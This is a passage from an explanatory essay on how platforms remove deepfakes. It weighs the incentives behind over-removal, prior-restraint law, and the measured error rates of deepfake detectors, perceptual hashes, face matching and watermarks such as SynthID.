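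If this is right, platforms will remove more than speakers would have withheld under the same law. Wu treats this comparison as essential because any liability for speech makes people cautious, and if that were the only problem, the remedy would be to change the law for everyone. In the threshold rule, the speaker and the platform may face the same M, but W is large for the speaker and tiny for the platform.

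The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a local law that made booksellers liable for obscene books whether or not they knew what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller would stock only what he had read, and that the public would lose lawful books through a censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered".

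Liability that begins only when someone complains is milder, because the platform does not have to inspect everything. But Wu points out that the platform may then remove whatever anyone complains about, with little thought about whether the complaint is sound.

### How well the premises hold

The $50,000 is the weakest number in the platform's calculation because it is a statutory maximum. The expected cost of a miss is lower, since the regulator has to learn of the miss, choose to pursue it and show that the platform did not reasonably comply. If one miss in 1,000 led to a $50,000 penalty, M would be $50 and the platform's threshold would be 5/55, or 0.09, almost the same as society's. At one in 10,000, M would be $5 and the threshold 0.5, and the platform would leave up many items that exceed society's threshold for removal. The same law can therefore produce too much removal or too little,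 depending on how often the regulator enforces it.

Kreimer argues that intermediaries dislike risk and will drop a troublesome customer as insurance, even when a penalty is unlikely and the expected loss is no greater than the expected gain. This seems more plausible for a small host than for Meta or Google, which could absorb many fines of $50,000. Large platforms have more reason to fear losing India's safe harbour, a risk that per-item figures don't measure.

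Users may not leave a platform that removes too much, because they may not notice what is missing. Some economists of law expect the threat of losing users to restrain platforms. Kreimer grants that this claim is "not wholly baseless", since an internet provider that blocked all pornography might well lose customers. But a provider that quietly failed to connect to a third of it might keep them. In 2005 he found that Google's default image filter cut the results of a search for "sex" from 1.7 million sites to 1.12 million, and users could learn of the filter only by opening the preferences page. Users who leave a platform also give up contacts and habits. Commercial pressure can even encourage removal. Yahoo closed all its user-created chat rooms in the United States in 2005, after advertisers withdrew because some of the rooms appeared to contain child sex content.

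The pressure probably depends on who is speaking. A comedian with two million followers can embarrass a platform into restoring a sketch within hours. The person who filmed the corridor may have no followers and may not want attention. The platform's W is then high for famous speakers and close to zero for unknown ones, although an unknown speaker's video may matter more to the public.

Some platforms remove too little, as Meta did with the Ronaldo advertisement and the video of the Scottish councillor. These cases show that the theory's premise of a small stake can fail, though they do not refute the theory itself, which concerns platforms that expect a penalty for a miss. Wu notes that auction sites lose significant revenue with each item they block, and the same must be true of paid advertising. The fraudulent advertisement with the AI-made Pike may earn the platform more than the comedian's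 sketch and the corridor recording together. Without a serious penalty, a platform could easily remove too little paid fraud and too much unpaid speech.

The theory therefore predicts that over-removal is likely when enforcement is credible, the item earns the platform little, its lawfulness is hard to judge and the speaker has no influence. Studies of takedown notices have found both over-removal and under-removal.

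Collateral censorship does not always justify immunity for platforms. Wu argues that the problem comes from applying a law written for speakers to companies with different incentives. When legislators write a duty specifically for intermediaries, they can adjust it to those incentives, and they should change it if they have done this badly. The Take It Down Act's removal rules and India's duties on synthetic media apply specifically to platforms, so on this view the objection to them is that their penalties are lopsided.

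Balanced penalties are easier to calculate than to enact. A platform that loses $50,000 for each miss would adopt a threshold of 0.1 only if it also lost about $5,600 for each wrongful removal. The threshold would also be 0.1 if a wrongful removal still cost $5 and the expected penalty for a miss fell to $45. If both penalties were large, the platform would have good reason to hire reviewers, but it might also decide that videos of politicians were not worth hosting.

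### The case against prior restraint

An older legal objection to broad orders is that a court should rule on speech only after people have heard it. Mulligan (2013), in *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press*, traces this objection to an English rule that courts would not forbid a libel in advance. American courts long followed the rule, even when the defendant had already lost a libel case. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that barred a newspaper from publishing anything "malicious, scandalous or defamatory". The order was broad because it covered future issues by description, much as the Sadhguru injunction covers future deepfakes.

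American law allows some advance control. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court set conditions for such schemes. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and has a short, fixed period in which to license it or go to court. The court must then decide promptly.

A platform's filter is not strictly a prior restraint, because Meyerson's definition, which Mulligan quotes, requires a judge or an official to examine particular speech before anyone has communicated it. Balkin concedes this but sees most of the same harms in what he calls "digital prior restraint". Once a platform has blocked an item, it stays blocked until someone there decides otherwise, so delay hurts the speaker and benefits the censor. No court has ruled on the item, and the platform has no duty to answer objections quickly.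 Mulligan goes further and argues that a law that gives intermediaries a motive to censor itself imposes a prior restraint, and that intermediaries need near-complete immunity.

American copyright law has worked in a similar way for more than two decades. To keep its protection from copyright suits, a platform must remove material without any finding by a judge. *Jawboning in Plain Sight* (2024), a study by the American think tank R Street, calls the result unconstitutional censorship and complains that "mere accusation is enough". But the system has survived, so American courts evidently do not treat every removal on demand as a forbidden restraint. American doctrine also does not bind judges in Delhi or Bombay.

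Maryland's censors dealt with films one at a time, but the detector in the first example flags 189,000 items, more than any court could hear. Legislators could still borrow the *Freedman* conditions by making the person who demands a removal prove the breach, and by setting a deadline for restoring lawful speech as strict as the one for removing unlawful speech. Current deadlines mostly favour removal. India, for example, allows three hours for an official direction but seven days for an uploader's complaint.

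### Grave and irreversible harm

Supporters of fast automated removal can accept the threshold rule and still want a very low threshold. If a fake intimate image does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 0.01. Wu cites several scholars who accept some over-removal to protect victims. One of them, Danielle Citron, wrote that even a balanced policy will sometimes deter too much and sometimes too little, and that how much of each error is acceptable depends on the conduct's value and the harm it may do. Susan Freiwald argued that a duty to remove defamatory posts can be worth having even if it has drawbacks.

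The argument is strong for intimate images. The person shown has usually complained, which makes a breach far more likely than for an item a detector has picked out of millions. And if the complaint is false, the public rarely loses much.

It is much weaker for political speech, because wrongful removals can be irreversible too. If the platform deletes the corridor recording two days before an election and restores it a week later, voters cannot vote again. If a platform deletes the only copy of footage of an atrocity, no one can refilm it. A very large M would also justify deleting everything. Without a detector, an upload in the first example has a 0.05% chance of being in breach, so if a miss were more than about 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the platform would have to delete all 10 million uploads under the rule.

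Supporters may also overestimate M, which should include only the harm that a removal would prevent. That can be much less than the item's total harm. Ho and colleagues make the same point about fraud, where even a perfect detector prevents nothing if its warning arrives after the victim has paid. This favours acting early, but early action need not mean deletion. Ho and colleagues suggest that more false alarms may be acceptable when they trigger a callback before a large transfer than when they block routine calls. A platform could likewise pause the investment advertisement featuring an AI-made Pike for an hour while somebody telephones her office. The pause would do an honest advertiser very little harm, so the platform could justify it at a much lower probability than a deletion. The same pause on the corridor recording would matter little in an ordinary week but a good deal on the eve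 of a vote.

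## Laboratory tests of detectors on authentic and synthetic media

The calculations for Joan Pike's platform assumed a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of authentic items. Detectors have performed much worse than that in most recent tests on material that has circulated online.

### How developers train and test a detector

Developers train a detector by giving a neural network many images labelled authentic or synthetic and adjusting its internal weights until the synthetic ones score higher. The network will use any difference that separates the two groups, including accidental ones. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, cite research on widely used collections in which the authentic images were compressed files of many shapes and the fakes were uncompressed squares. A detector can do well on such a collection by learning to recognise file formats. The authentic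 images also tend to be old. Eight of the fifteen collections that Keuper and Keuper surveyed took their authentic images from ImageNet, which dates from 2009.

Developers then test the network on images it has not seen. They usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the threshold score for removing an image, so a platform cannot tell from the AUC how many authentic images it would remove.

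Accuracy, the share of all items that a detector classifies correctly, depends on the mix of items as well as the threshold. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images, 79 of them fake. A program that called everything fake would be 79% accurate on that set, but only 1% accurate on a platform where 1% of uploads are synthetic. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on that platform. Many test sets avoid this problem by including equal numbers of authentic and synthetic images. But synthetic media is probably much rarer than that among ordinary uploads, and precision falls as prevalence falls. A platform therefore needs to know the false-positive rate and the recall separately, at the threshold it plans to use.

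### False positives on phone photographs

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, assembled a list of 935,399 smartphone photographs from the web. They ran twelve image detectors, eleven published methods and their own variant of one of these, on a sample of 9,115. One slow detector, DIRE, scored only 738. They treated every photograph as authentic, so every flag counted as a false positive.

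At the default threshold of 0.5, several detectors flagged no photographs and DIRE flagged 98.1%. These figures are not very informative, because some of the detectors label almost everything real and others almost everything fake. The researchers therefore set each detector's threshold so that its false-positive rate equalled its miss rate on a set of authentic and synthetic images. They did this once with a set whose fakes came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator typical of 2019, and once with a set from a 2026 competition with modern fakes. With thresholds from the first set, five detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the phone photographs. With thresholds from the second, all five wrongly flagged a larger share, and the rates across the twelve detectors ranged from 17% to 91%.

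| Detector | Phone photographs flagged, threshold fitted to GAN images | Phone photographs flagged, threshold fitted to modern fakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| IAPL | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| Effort | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| CLIP-RB | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| CNNDetection | 10.5% | 17.4% |

Some detectors' false-positive rates rose from zero at the default threshold to more than 50% at the modern one. Suppose a detector scores authentic photographs between 0.01 and 0.20, and modern fakes in nearly the same range. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags no photographs and no fakes. To catch half the fakes, its operator has to lower the threshold to about 0.10, which also flags roughly half the photographs. UnivFD comes close to this pattern, since the threshold that gave it a 0.2% false-positive rate catches almost none of the modern fakes.

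The range of 17% to 91% is not a forecast for platforms. The best of the twelve detectors had an AUC of 0.624 on the modern set, and a detector that weak will typically flag about 40% of authentic images when its two error rates are equal. A platform that wanted to protect authentic photographs would choose a higher threshold, but it would then catch very few fakes. When von Stryk and Keuper allowed 5% false positives on the modern set, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes, and at 1% none caught more than 3.8%.

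### Phone cameras as a cause of false alarms

Keuper and Keuper predicted in 2025 that modern phones would cause false alarms. A phone merges several exposures and often runs them through neural networks related to those that generate fakes, so a detector might mistake the phone's processing for synthesis. They tested this on a few dozen pictures from two recent iPhones, and most detectors did worse on these than on iPhone photographs from the web. One detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the web photographs to 50% on the new pictures. Differences in file format and size may have affected the comparison, because the new pictures were RAW files, which the phone saves without the usual compression, while most of the web photographs had been compressed and shrunk. In a second test, they avoided this problem by photographing the same scenes with the same phone in good light and in poor light,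 which requires more processing. The same detector's accuracy fell from 100% in good light to 50% in poor light, though again on very few pictures.

The larger study, which shares an author with the first, mostly failed to confirm the prediction. Von Stryk and Keuper compared photographs from phones that use heavy neural processing with photographs from phones that use none. Two detectors flagged the heavily processed photographs more often, four flagged them significantly less often, and six showed no clear difference. One detector's false-positive rate was 49 percentage points lower on the heavily processed photographs. The researchers suggest that newer phones remove sensor noise that this kind of detector mistakes for a trace of synthesis. Light made little difference for ten of the twelve detectors, whose false-positive rates varied by less than 8 percentage points between bright and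 dark scenes.

However, every heavily processed photograph in this comparison came from a phone released between 2018 and 2020. Only 212 photographs in the whole collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the study provides almost no evidence about the phones most people now carry.

Newer phones also make it harder to say what an authentic photograph is. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras that invent detail when they zoom in or brighten a dark scene. Usually this only sharpens edges and textures. But in one example, AI zoom changes an R and an M on a licence plate to an A and an N, and in another it alters a person's gaze and teeth. Von Stryk and Keuper count a photograph as authentic if a camera captured a physical scene, and as fake if a generative model synthesised its content. The photograph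 of the licence plate meets both definitions. India's exclusion for routine editing would not clearly cover it, because the change alters the photograph's meaning.

Masud and colleagues propose that the camera store in the photograph's metadata a small program, about 180 kilobytes, that anyone could use to reconstruct the picture as it was before the AI step. This could help in a courtroom, but it would help less on platforms that strip metadata from uploads.

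### Silent speakers and compressed files

False positives also depend on whether the person in a video is speaking. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published video detectors on three collections of real conversations. They cut the recordings into four-second clips and compared clips of the same person speaking and silent. All 16 detectors tended to score the silent clips as more likely to be fake in RealTalk, a collection of YouTube conversations, and 14 did so in each of the other two collections. With thresholds recalibrated on RealTalk, the median false-positive rate was 7.4% for silent clips and 2.8% for speaking ones.

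The likely cause is a popular training set, FaceForensics++. Several of the methods used to make its fakes reduce mouth movement, while few people in its authentic videos keep their mouths still. The set's test videos have the same imbalance, so a developer who tests on them will not notice the problem. To confirm that movement mattered, Cascone and colleagues edited only the lips in a set of fake videos. One detector caught 93.5% of the fakes when the mouths were still and 50.3% when the lips moved twice as much as normal, so forgers could avoid detection by exaggerating lip movement. These detectors would be more likely to flag a real video of Pike listening in silence while an aide called her tax plan a con than a video in which she said so herself.

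Cascone and colleagues also cite earlier research in which detectors' error rates differed between demographic groups. A single false-positive rate for a whole platform would hide these differences, as well as the one between silent and speaking people.

Compression and other processing can cause both false positives and misses. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) put authentic and synthetic images through random chains of up to five steps, drawn from 35 kinds of processing that included blurring, recompression and invisible watermarks. They compared 14 detectors' results on the processed and unprocessed images, using a threshold of 0.5. After processing, conventional detectors generally flagged more authentic images and missed more fakes. Repeated compression worsened results even at its mildest setting, though for these detectors it mainly increased misses. The general AI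 model in the comparison produced more false positives but fewer misses.

Pike's corridor recording went through two messaging apps, each of which would normally compress it. If compression affects video detectors as it did these image detectors, it is more likely to make them miss a fake than flag a real recording as synthetic, although it can cause both errors.

Among conventional detectors not trained on REALIS images, the best had an AUC of 0.550 on the hardest processed set, barely better than chance. Training on the collection raised the best AUC to 0.752. A platform that trains a detector on its own uploads could therefore do considerably better than these published tools, but at 0.752 it would still flag many authentic images and miss many synthetic ones.

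### The cost of keeping false positives low

BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, tested the April 2026 version of its own product on images and videos that had circulated on social media in 2024 (Miyachi and Uys, 2026, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*). With the threshold set so that 1% of authentic items were wrongly flagged, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. At the default threshold of 0.5, the video detector caught 224 of 385 fakes (58%) but also flagged 59 of 429 authentic videos (14%).

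In the earlier example of 10 million uploads, lowering recall from 90% to 24% would cut the flagged fakes from 90,000 to 24,000 but leave all 99,000 false positives, so about one flag in five would be right about origin. The 24% is uncertain because the threshold depended on only about four videos, 1% of the 429 authentic ones. The threshold also came from the test videos, whereas a platform has to choose one before it knows what people will upload.

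The same product caught 99.9% of fakes on an older benchmark, GenImage, at the same 1% false-positive rate. It caught at least 95% on several newer collections, including images from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. Results can therefore differ greatly between test sets, even when all the images come from social media.

BitMind responds to new generators by continually retraining. On a fixed set of images from recent generators, the AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. At the default threshold, the April version also caught 92% of images and 80% of videos generated more than two months after its release. That test included no authentic items, so it could not measure the false-positive rate.

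Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, measured how well detectors perform over time without retraining. They collected 10,866 AI-generated images that appeared on X between 2023 and 2025, and an equal number of real photographs that users posted with misleading captions. They tested three specialised detectors at fixed cut-offs and three general AI models, which were asked whether each image was AI-made or real. Overall recall ranged from 41% to 70% and false-positive rates from 15% to 31%. Recall fell sharply over the three years, while false-positive rates stayed fairly stable. A specialised detector called RINE caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025, and recall for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 82% to 62%.

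The labels in this study are imperfect. They come from Community Notes, which volunteers on X write to add context to misleading posts. The researchers sorted the notes using keywords and Gemma 3 itself. They then checked 100 images of each kind by hand and agreed with 91% of the AI labels and 92% of the miscaptioned labels. Some apparent false positives may therefore be edited or synthetic images with the wrong label. Mislabelling could explain the whole drop in recall only if it had grown a great deal.

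The false-positive rates probably held steady because the thresholds and the kinds of authentic photographs tested changed little. A platform that keeps its threshold fixed as generators improve should expect to wrongly flag a similar number of authentic photographs and miss more and more fakes. If it lowers the threshold to catch the new fakes, its false-positive rate rises towards those von Stryk and Keuper found after refitting.

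*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on images that people had used as evidence for claims about public events. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, found through news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts, and 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. At a threshold of 0.5, ten specialised visual detectors caught an average of 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. For eight general AI models, the averages were 52% and 6%. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best overall, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

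The general models' advantage may not extend to a new deepfake, such as a video of Pike in a corridor, which would offer far fewer clues. In the test, they sometimes identified a fake from a watermark, a caption or background knowledge of the event. One model classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly on the basis that the sign had survived. For 126 images with surrounding text or other material, cropping it out reduced the general models' average recall by about 13 percentage points and raised the visual detectors' by 5. The general models' training data may also have included some of the fakes, or reports about them.

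Combining detectors has limited benefit because they often miss the same images. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors tested classified the image as real. Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors classified both versions as real. In one case, somebody had edited two parked vehicles out of a photograph as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard, and no detector told the two versions apart.

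Commercial services show the same trade-off. Deshmukh and colleagues tested five of them. Neural Defend caught 99% of the fakes but flagged three of the 21 authentic images. Three others flagged none of the authentic images but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. With so few authentic images, a service that flagged none could still have a true false-positive rate of more than 10%.

| Test | Authentic items | Synthetic items | Detectors and threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
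|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Miyachi and Uys, videos | 429 | 385 | One, set for 1% false positives | 1% | 24% |
| The same videos | 429 | 385 | One, at 0.5 | 14% | 58% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues, images | 10,866 | 10,866 | Six, at fixed cut-offs or by yes-or-no answer | 15–31% | 41–70% |
| Yu and colleagues, visual detectors | 638 | 600 | Ten, at 0.5 | 2–26% | 16–38% |
| Yu and colleagues, general AI models | 638 | 600 | Eight, by yes-or-no answer | 1–17% | 37–62% |
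| Deshmukh and colleagues, commercial services | 21 | 79 | Five, at 0.5 | 0–14% | 25–99% |

### Human reviewers as a safeguard

A platform could have people check what the detector flags, but this works only if they can recognise an authentic item, and untrained people often cannot. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 volunteers ten authentic and ten synthetic images each, of the kind that people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", the volunteers rejected 35.8% of the authentic images and accepted 34.6% of the synthetic ones. They rejected 51.3% of the authentic receipts. They did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

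The test may have made people more suspicious than they would be on a platform, because the researchers had told them to expect some fakes and half the images were synthetic. But a reviewer working through a queue of flagged items also expects fakes.

Suppose reviewers with these error rates checked all 189,000 flags in the original example of 10 million uploads. If their mistakes were independent of the detector's, they would confirm about 58,900 of the 90,000 fakes and wrongly confirm about 35,400 of the 99,000 authentic items. The platform would remove almost two thirds fewer authentic items, but it would also restore more than 31,000 fakes that the detector had caught. About 62% of the items removed would be fake, up from 48%.

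The volunteers' accuracy rose to 82% when they reported complete certainty, so a platform could act on confident judgements and send the rest to someone else. Giving people more time might not help. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were 72% correct, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were 61% correct, presumably because people spent longest on the hardest images.

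Tan and colleagues also gave the images to four general AI models. None rejected any of the 200 authentic images, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the synthetic ones, and an average of 6% of those from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. The human and AI errors were largely uncorrelated, which supports using both. But the perfect record on authentic images may not carry over to other material, since the general models that Yu and colleagues tested flagged 1% to 17% of news and other photographs.

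Tan and colleagues deliberately recruited people without forensic training, so their study does not show whether trained reviewers would do better. Practice alone did not help the volunteers, who were about as accurate on their last five images as on their first five. A professional's main advantage may be access to evidence outside the image. The reviewers who checked the labels for WildAIGC-Bench relied on creators' admissions, original photographs and published investigations as well as visible marks.

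That kind of evidence takes time to find. Yu and colleagues note that a small edit may be discovered days after publication, when a reporter finds the original. Chrysidis and colleagues report that, for half the AI-generated images that received a note on X, the first one took more than 11 hours to appear. The platform in Pike's case had 24 hours, and India allows three hours for an official direction. A trained reviewer with that little time may have to judge the image by eye, much as the volunteers did.

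### From test sets to a live platform

None of these tests used a random sample of what people upload. The authentic items were mostly old phone photographs, press pictures, recorded conversations or photographs that had already attracted a complaint. Von Stryk and Keuper removed almost 100,000 screenshots, illustrations, maps and other non-photographs, about a tenth of their list, and Yu and colleagues excluded obviously stylised artwork. A platform has to score all of this material, and its false-positive rate on screenshots of news sites or clips with beauty filters could be very different from the rates in these tests.

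The published rates also apply only to the detectors tested. A large platform may use its own detector, train it on the platform's uploads, and combine its score with the age of the account or the number of complaints. This could make it much more accurate than any detector in the table. But the people who made the test fakes were not trying to evade that platform's detector, while the swindler who posted the fake advertisement of Pike can keep altering and re-uploading it until a version stays up.

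An average false-positive rate also doesn't show how errors fall on one person. If an order protects a minister who mostly appears sitting and listening in long parliamentary sessions, the relevant rate is the one for silent people. Her opponents may also film her with the same few phones, and an error that one phone causes would recur in every clip from it. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate across the whole platform could therefore have a much higher rate for her.

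Laboratory labels also stop at origin, so even a perfect score would not show how many lawful synthetic videos a platform would remove.

The platform could measure its errors by checking random samples of what it removed and what it left up. False positives would be fairly easy to count, because in the example of 10 million uploads they make up about half of all flags. Misses would be much harder to count, because only about one in 1,000 of the items left up would be a fake. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and someone would have to establish the origin of all 10,000 to find them.

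## Matching copies, faces and watermarks instead of detecting synthesis

The main reply to critics of detectors is that platforms can compare an upload with something they already know, such as an earlier fake, a person's face or an AI company's watermark, instead of judging whether it looks synthetic. Matching can be far more accurate than detection, but a match rarely shows whether the upload is unlawful.

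### Hashes of known files

An exact hash is a code computed from every byte of a file. Identical copies of the swindler's advertisement have the same code, and different files almost never do, so a match shows that the platform has encountered this exact file before. But changing a single byte changes the code, so the swindler can avoid a match by re-encoding the video or trimming a second from it.

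A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like, so it changes little when the image is slightly altered. PDQ, Meta's version, reduces an image to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values and stores the broad pattern as 256 ones and zeros. Software counts the positions at which two hashes differ and reports a match if there are few enough. The software can also compare videos frame by frame.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested such hashes on a collection of 98,985 images, mostly product photographs. They altered 2,000 of the images in 35 ways and set the threshold so that an unrelated pair would match about once in ten million comparisons. PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies. Compression and resizing hardly affected it, but it found none of the copies that had lost 30% of each side, been rotated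 by 15 degrees or appeared inside a screenshot. The best AI-based fingerprint found 75.5% of all the copies.

A platform compares every upload with every stored item, so even one false match in 10 million comparisons can add up to many errors when the collection is large. In the same test, PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 images that were not in the collection, or about 1%. With 10 million stored images, the same threshold would produce an average of one false match per upload. An order about one person requires far fewer stored images. If a platform stored 20 fake images of Pike and checked 10 million uploads, it should expect about 20 false matches, compared with the detector's 99,000 false positives in the earlier example.

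Twenty is probably too low, because false matches cluster among images that look alike. Most false matches in the test were between near-copies, such as the same artwork on phone cases for different models. Kazempourradi and colleagues had removed many near-copies beforehand. When they kept these in, the threshold had to be so strict that PDQ found only 21.4% of the altered copies. Images of a minister who speaks from the same lectern every week would include many near-copies. Cruder hashes also match unrelated pictures. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, shows that an older 64-bit hash gave almost the same code to pictures of different small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee and a coffee mug.

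The most damaging false match would be with the original footage used to make the fake. If a forger changes only Pike's lips in a real press conference, the fake and the original look almost the same, and a platform that stores the fake's hash could delete the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test this case, but they compared stored photographs with recoloured or re-mounted versions. One AI-based fingerprint matched 139 of 216 versions, and PDQ matched 31. A tool that catches more altered copies may therefore put the original at greater risk. Checking the geometry of each match halved PDQ's false matches in the main test, but many near-copies still passed because their geometry also agreed.

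### Faces and voices

Face matching can find a new fake that shares no footage with an old one. YouTube's likeness detection tool requires a person to submit an identity document and a short video of their face, then searches new uploads for that face. The person reviews the matches and may request removal, and YouTube considers factors such as parody and satire before it decides. YouTube extended the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Android Authority reported that by May YouTube was preparing to open the tool to all eligible adults.

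A match shows only that a video appears to contain the person's face. YouTube warns users that the tool may show them authentic clips, such as excerpts from their own videos on other channels, and that it cannot remove these under its privacy rules. It also concedes that the tool misses some fakes, but does not say how often either happens.

Creators who used the tool in its first year asked for relatively few removals. A YouTube vice-president told Axios that most of what these creators found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". If YouTube had removed every match automatically, it would mostly have taken down videos that the people shown in them were content to leave up.

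But this is not an error rate, because a creator may tolerate an unlawful video that brings publicity, and a politician may want a lawful one removed. Pike could report the corridor recording as a fake. YouTube's rule protects authentic footage, but someone would have to decide whether the recording was authentic, and the face match would not help them do that.

YouTube plans to extend the tool to voices. Voice matching could find a cloned voice over unrelated pictures, which face matching misses. But a better clone matches the real speaker more closely, so voice matching cannot distinguish cloned speech from real speech either.

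### Watermarks and the SynthID tests

An AI company can also mark its own output. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, uses one neural network to add an imperceptible pattern to a finished image and another to detect it. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested the version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, with 30 kinds of alteration. With the threshold set for 0.1% false positives, the detector found 99.98% of the marked images, and 99.72% when each alteration was at its most severe.

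In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) found a much lower figure outside the laboratory. The test used 200 images from X made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 200 ordinary photographs from Flickr. OpenAI's verification tool found the SynthID watermark in only 36 of the AI images (18%) and in none of the photographs.

The low figure mostly reflects when OpenAI switched the watermark on. None of the 145 images posted between 21 and 24 April 2026 carried a detectable mark, compared with 36 of the 55 posted over the next four days. OpenAI did not announce the watermark until 19 May. People may have made the 19 later unmarked images before the watermark was switched on, OpenAI may have been adding it gradually, or processing may have damaged it. Some of the images may also have come from another generator, which cannot be ruled out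 because X strips the metadata that would have confirmed their origin.

Finding no watermark in 200 photographs is encouraging but does not establish a very low false-positive rate. By Ali's calculation, the true rate could be as high as 1.83%, or about 181,000 false matches among the 9.9 million authentic uploads in the earlier example. At Google's laboratory setting of 0.1%, there would be 9,900. A commercial detector from Hive also flagged none of the 200 photographs, and it caught 168 of the AI images, probably because its developers had trained it on that generator. Every AI image that the watermark check found was also caught by at least one detector.

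A watermark's false-positive rate also depends on how the software reads it. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the checking tools for TrustMark, an openly available watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. TrustMark hides a 100-bit code and corrects a limited number of damaged bits. An unmarked image yields random bits, which are sometimes close enough to a valid code that the error correction turns them into one. When the researchers looked for one expected code and required 74 of the 100 bits to agree, they found no false matches in the 85 unmarked images.

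A chatbot that relays a watermark reader's results can introduce further errors. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when he uploaded a second file in a conversation, Google's Gemini chatbot repeated its result for the first. It therefore reported a real photograph as watermarked if an AI image had come first. Google fixed the fault in July 2026. Earlier, in January, The Intercept (2026) received contradictory answers from Gemini about a doctored White House photograph. A platform that queried the watermark reader directly would avoid the chatbot's mistakes but could introduce its own.

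### What a watermark or signed record proves

Even a correctly detected watermark does not prove that a recording is fake. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a SynthID match means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the item. If the person who filmed Pike in the corridor had used a Google tool to brighten the picture, the recording could carry the mark even though every word in it was real. A supporter of Pike could also make such an edit and circulate the marked version to discredit the recording.

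A missing mark proves very little. Google's help page states that Google's AI did not make or edit an item that has no SynthID mark, but it also says that repeated alterations can make a mark undetectable. OpenAI's *Content provenance* more carefully treats a negative result as an absence of evidence, and it advises human review when the stakes are high. Each company's tool recognises only the output of that company's AI, so a platform has to run a separate check for each company.

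Watermarking is spreading quickly. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that more than 100 billion items carried SynthID by May 2026, and lists OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao among its adopters. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that since 2 December 2026 the EU's duty to mark synthetic output has also applied to AI systems that were on the market before August. But Jia and colleagues point out that people can run a model without its marking component, which fraudsters have good reason to do. They also cite a benchmark in which software detected the TrustMark watermark in only 21.7% of marked images after an AI model had regenerated them.

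Signed records hold more detail than a watermark but disappear more easily. The C2PA standard attaches a cryptographically signed account of an item's origin and edits. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the account since it was signed, but not that the account is complete or the scene is genuine. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove the record. A signed original on the phone could still help the person who filmed Pike win an appeal.

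### Correct matches that remove lawful speech

Matching can cause wrongful removals even when the match is correct. If a television report warns viewers about a fake advertisement and shows a clip of it, the clip matches the stored copy because the frames are the same. A rule that removes any video containing those frames would delete the report as well as the advertisement.

The fact-checking site Snopes used SynthID to show that a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-made. The watermark had survived screenshots on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. An article that reproduced the picture to debunk it would match for the same reason, so a more robust watermark catches more rebuttals of a fake as well as more copies of it.

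The table assumes that the platform has stored the fraudulent advertisement and that both the advertisement and the comedian's sketch were made with AI tools that add watermarks.

| Check | What a match shows | Common cause of a miss | Which of Pike's videos could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The same file | Any change to the file | Unaltered copies of the advertisement |
| Perceptual hash | Nearly the same picture | Cropping, rotation, framing | The advertisement and the news report |
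| Face match | The person's face or a likeness of it | Hidden face, or voice alone | All four |
| Watermark | A participating AI tool made or edited at least part of it | Unmarked generator, or a damaged mark | The advertisement, the sketch and the news report; the corridor recording if such a tool edited it |
| Signed record | An unchanged statement of origin | Stripped metadata | None, unless the record survives uploading |

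YouTube's likeness tool reduces this danger because a match starts a review instead of a removal. This approach works while enrolled users request few removals, but it would be harder to sustain under a deadline of a few hours.

### "Equivalent" content under EU law

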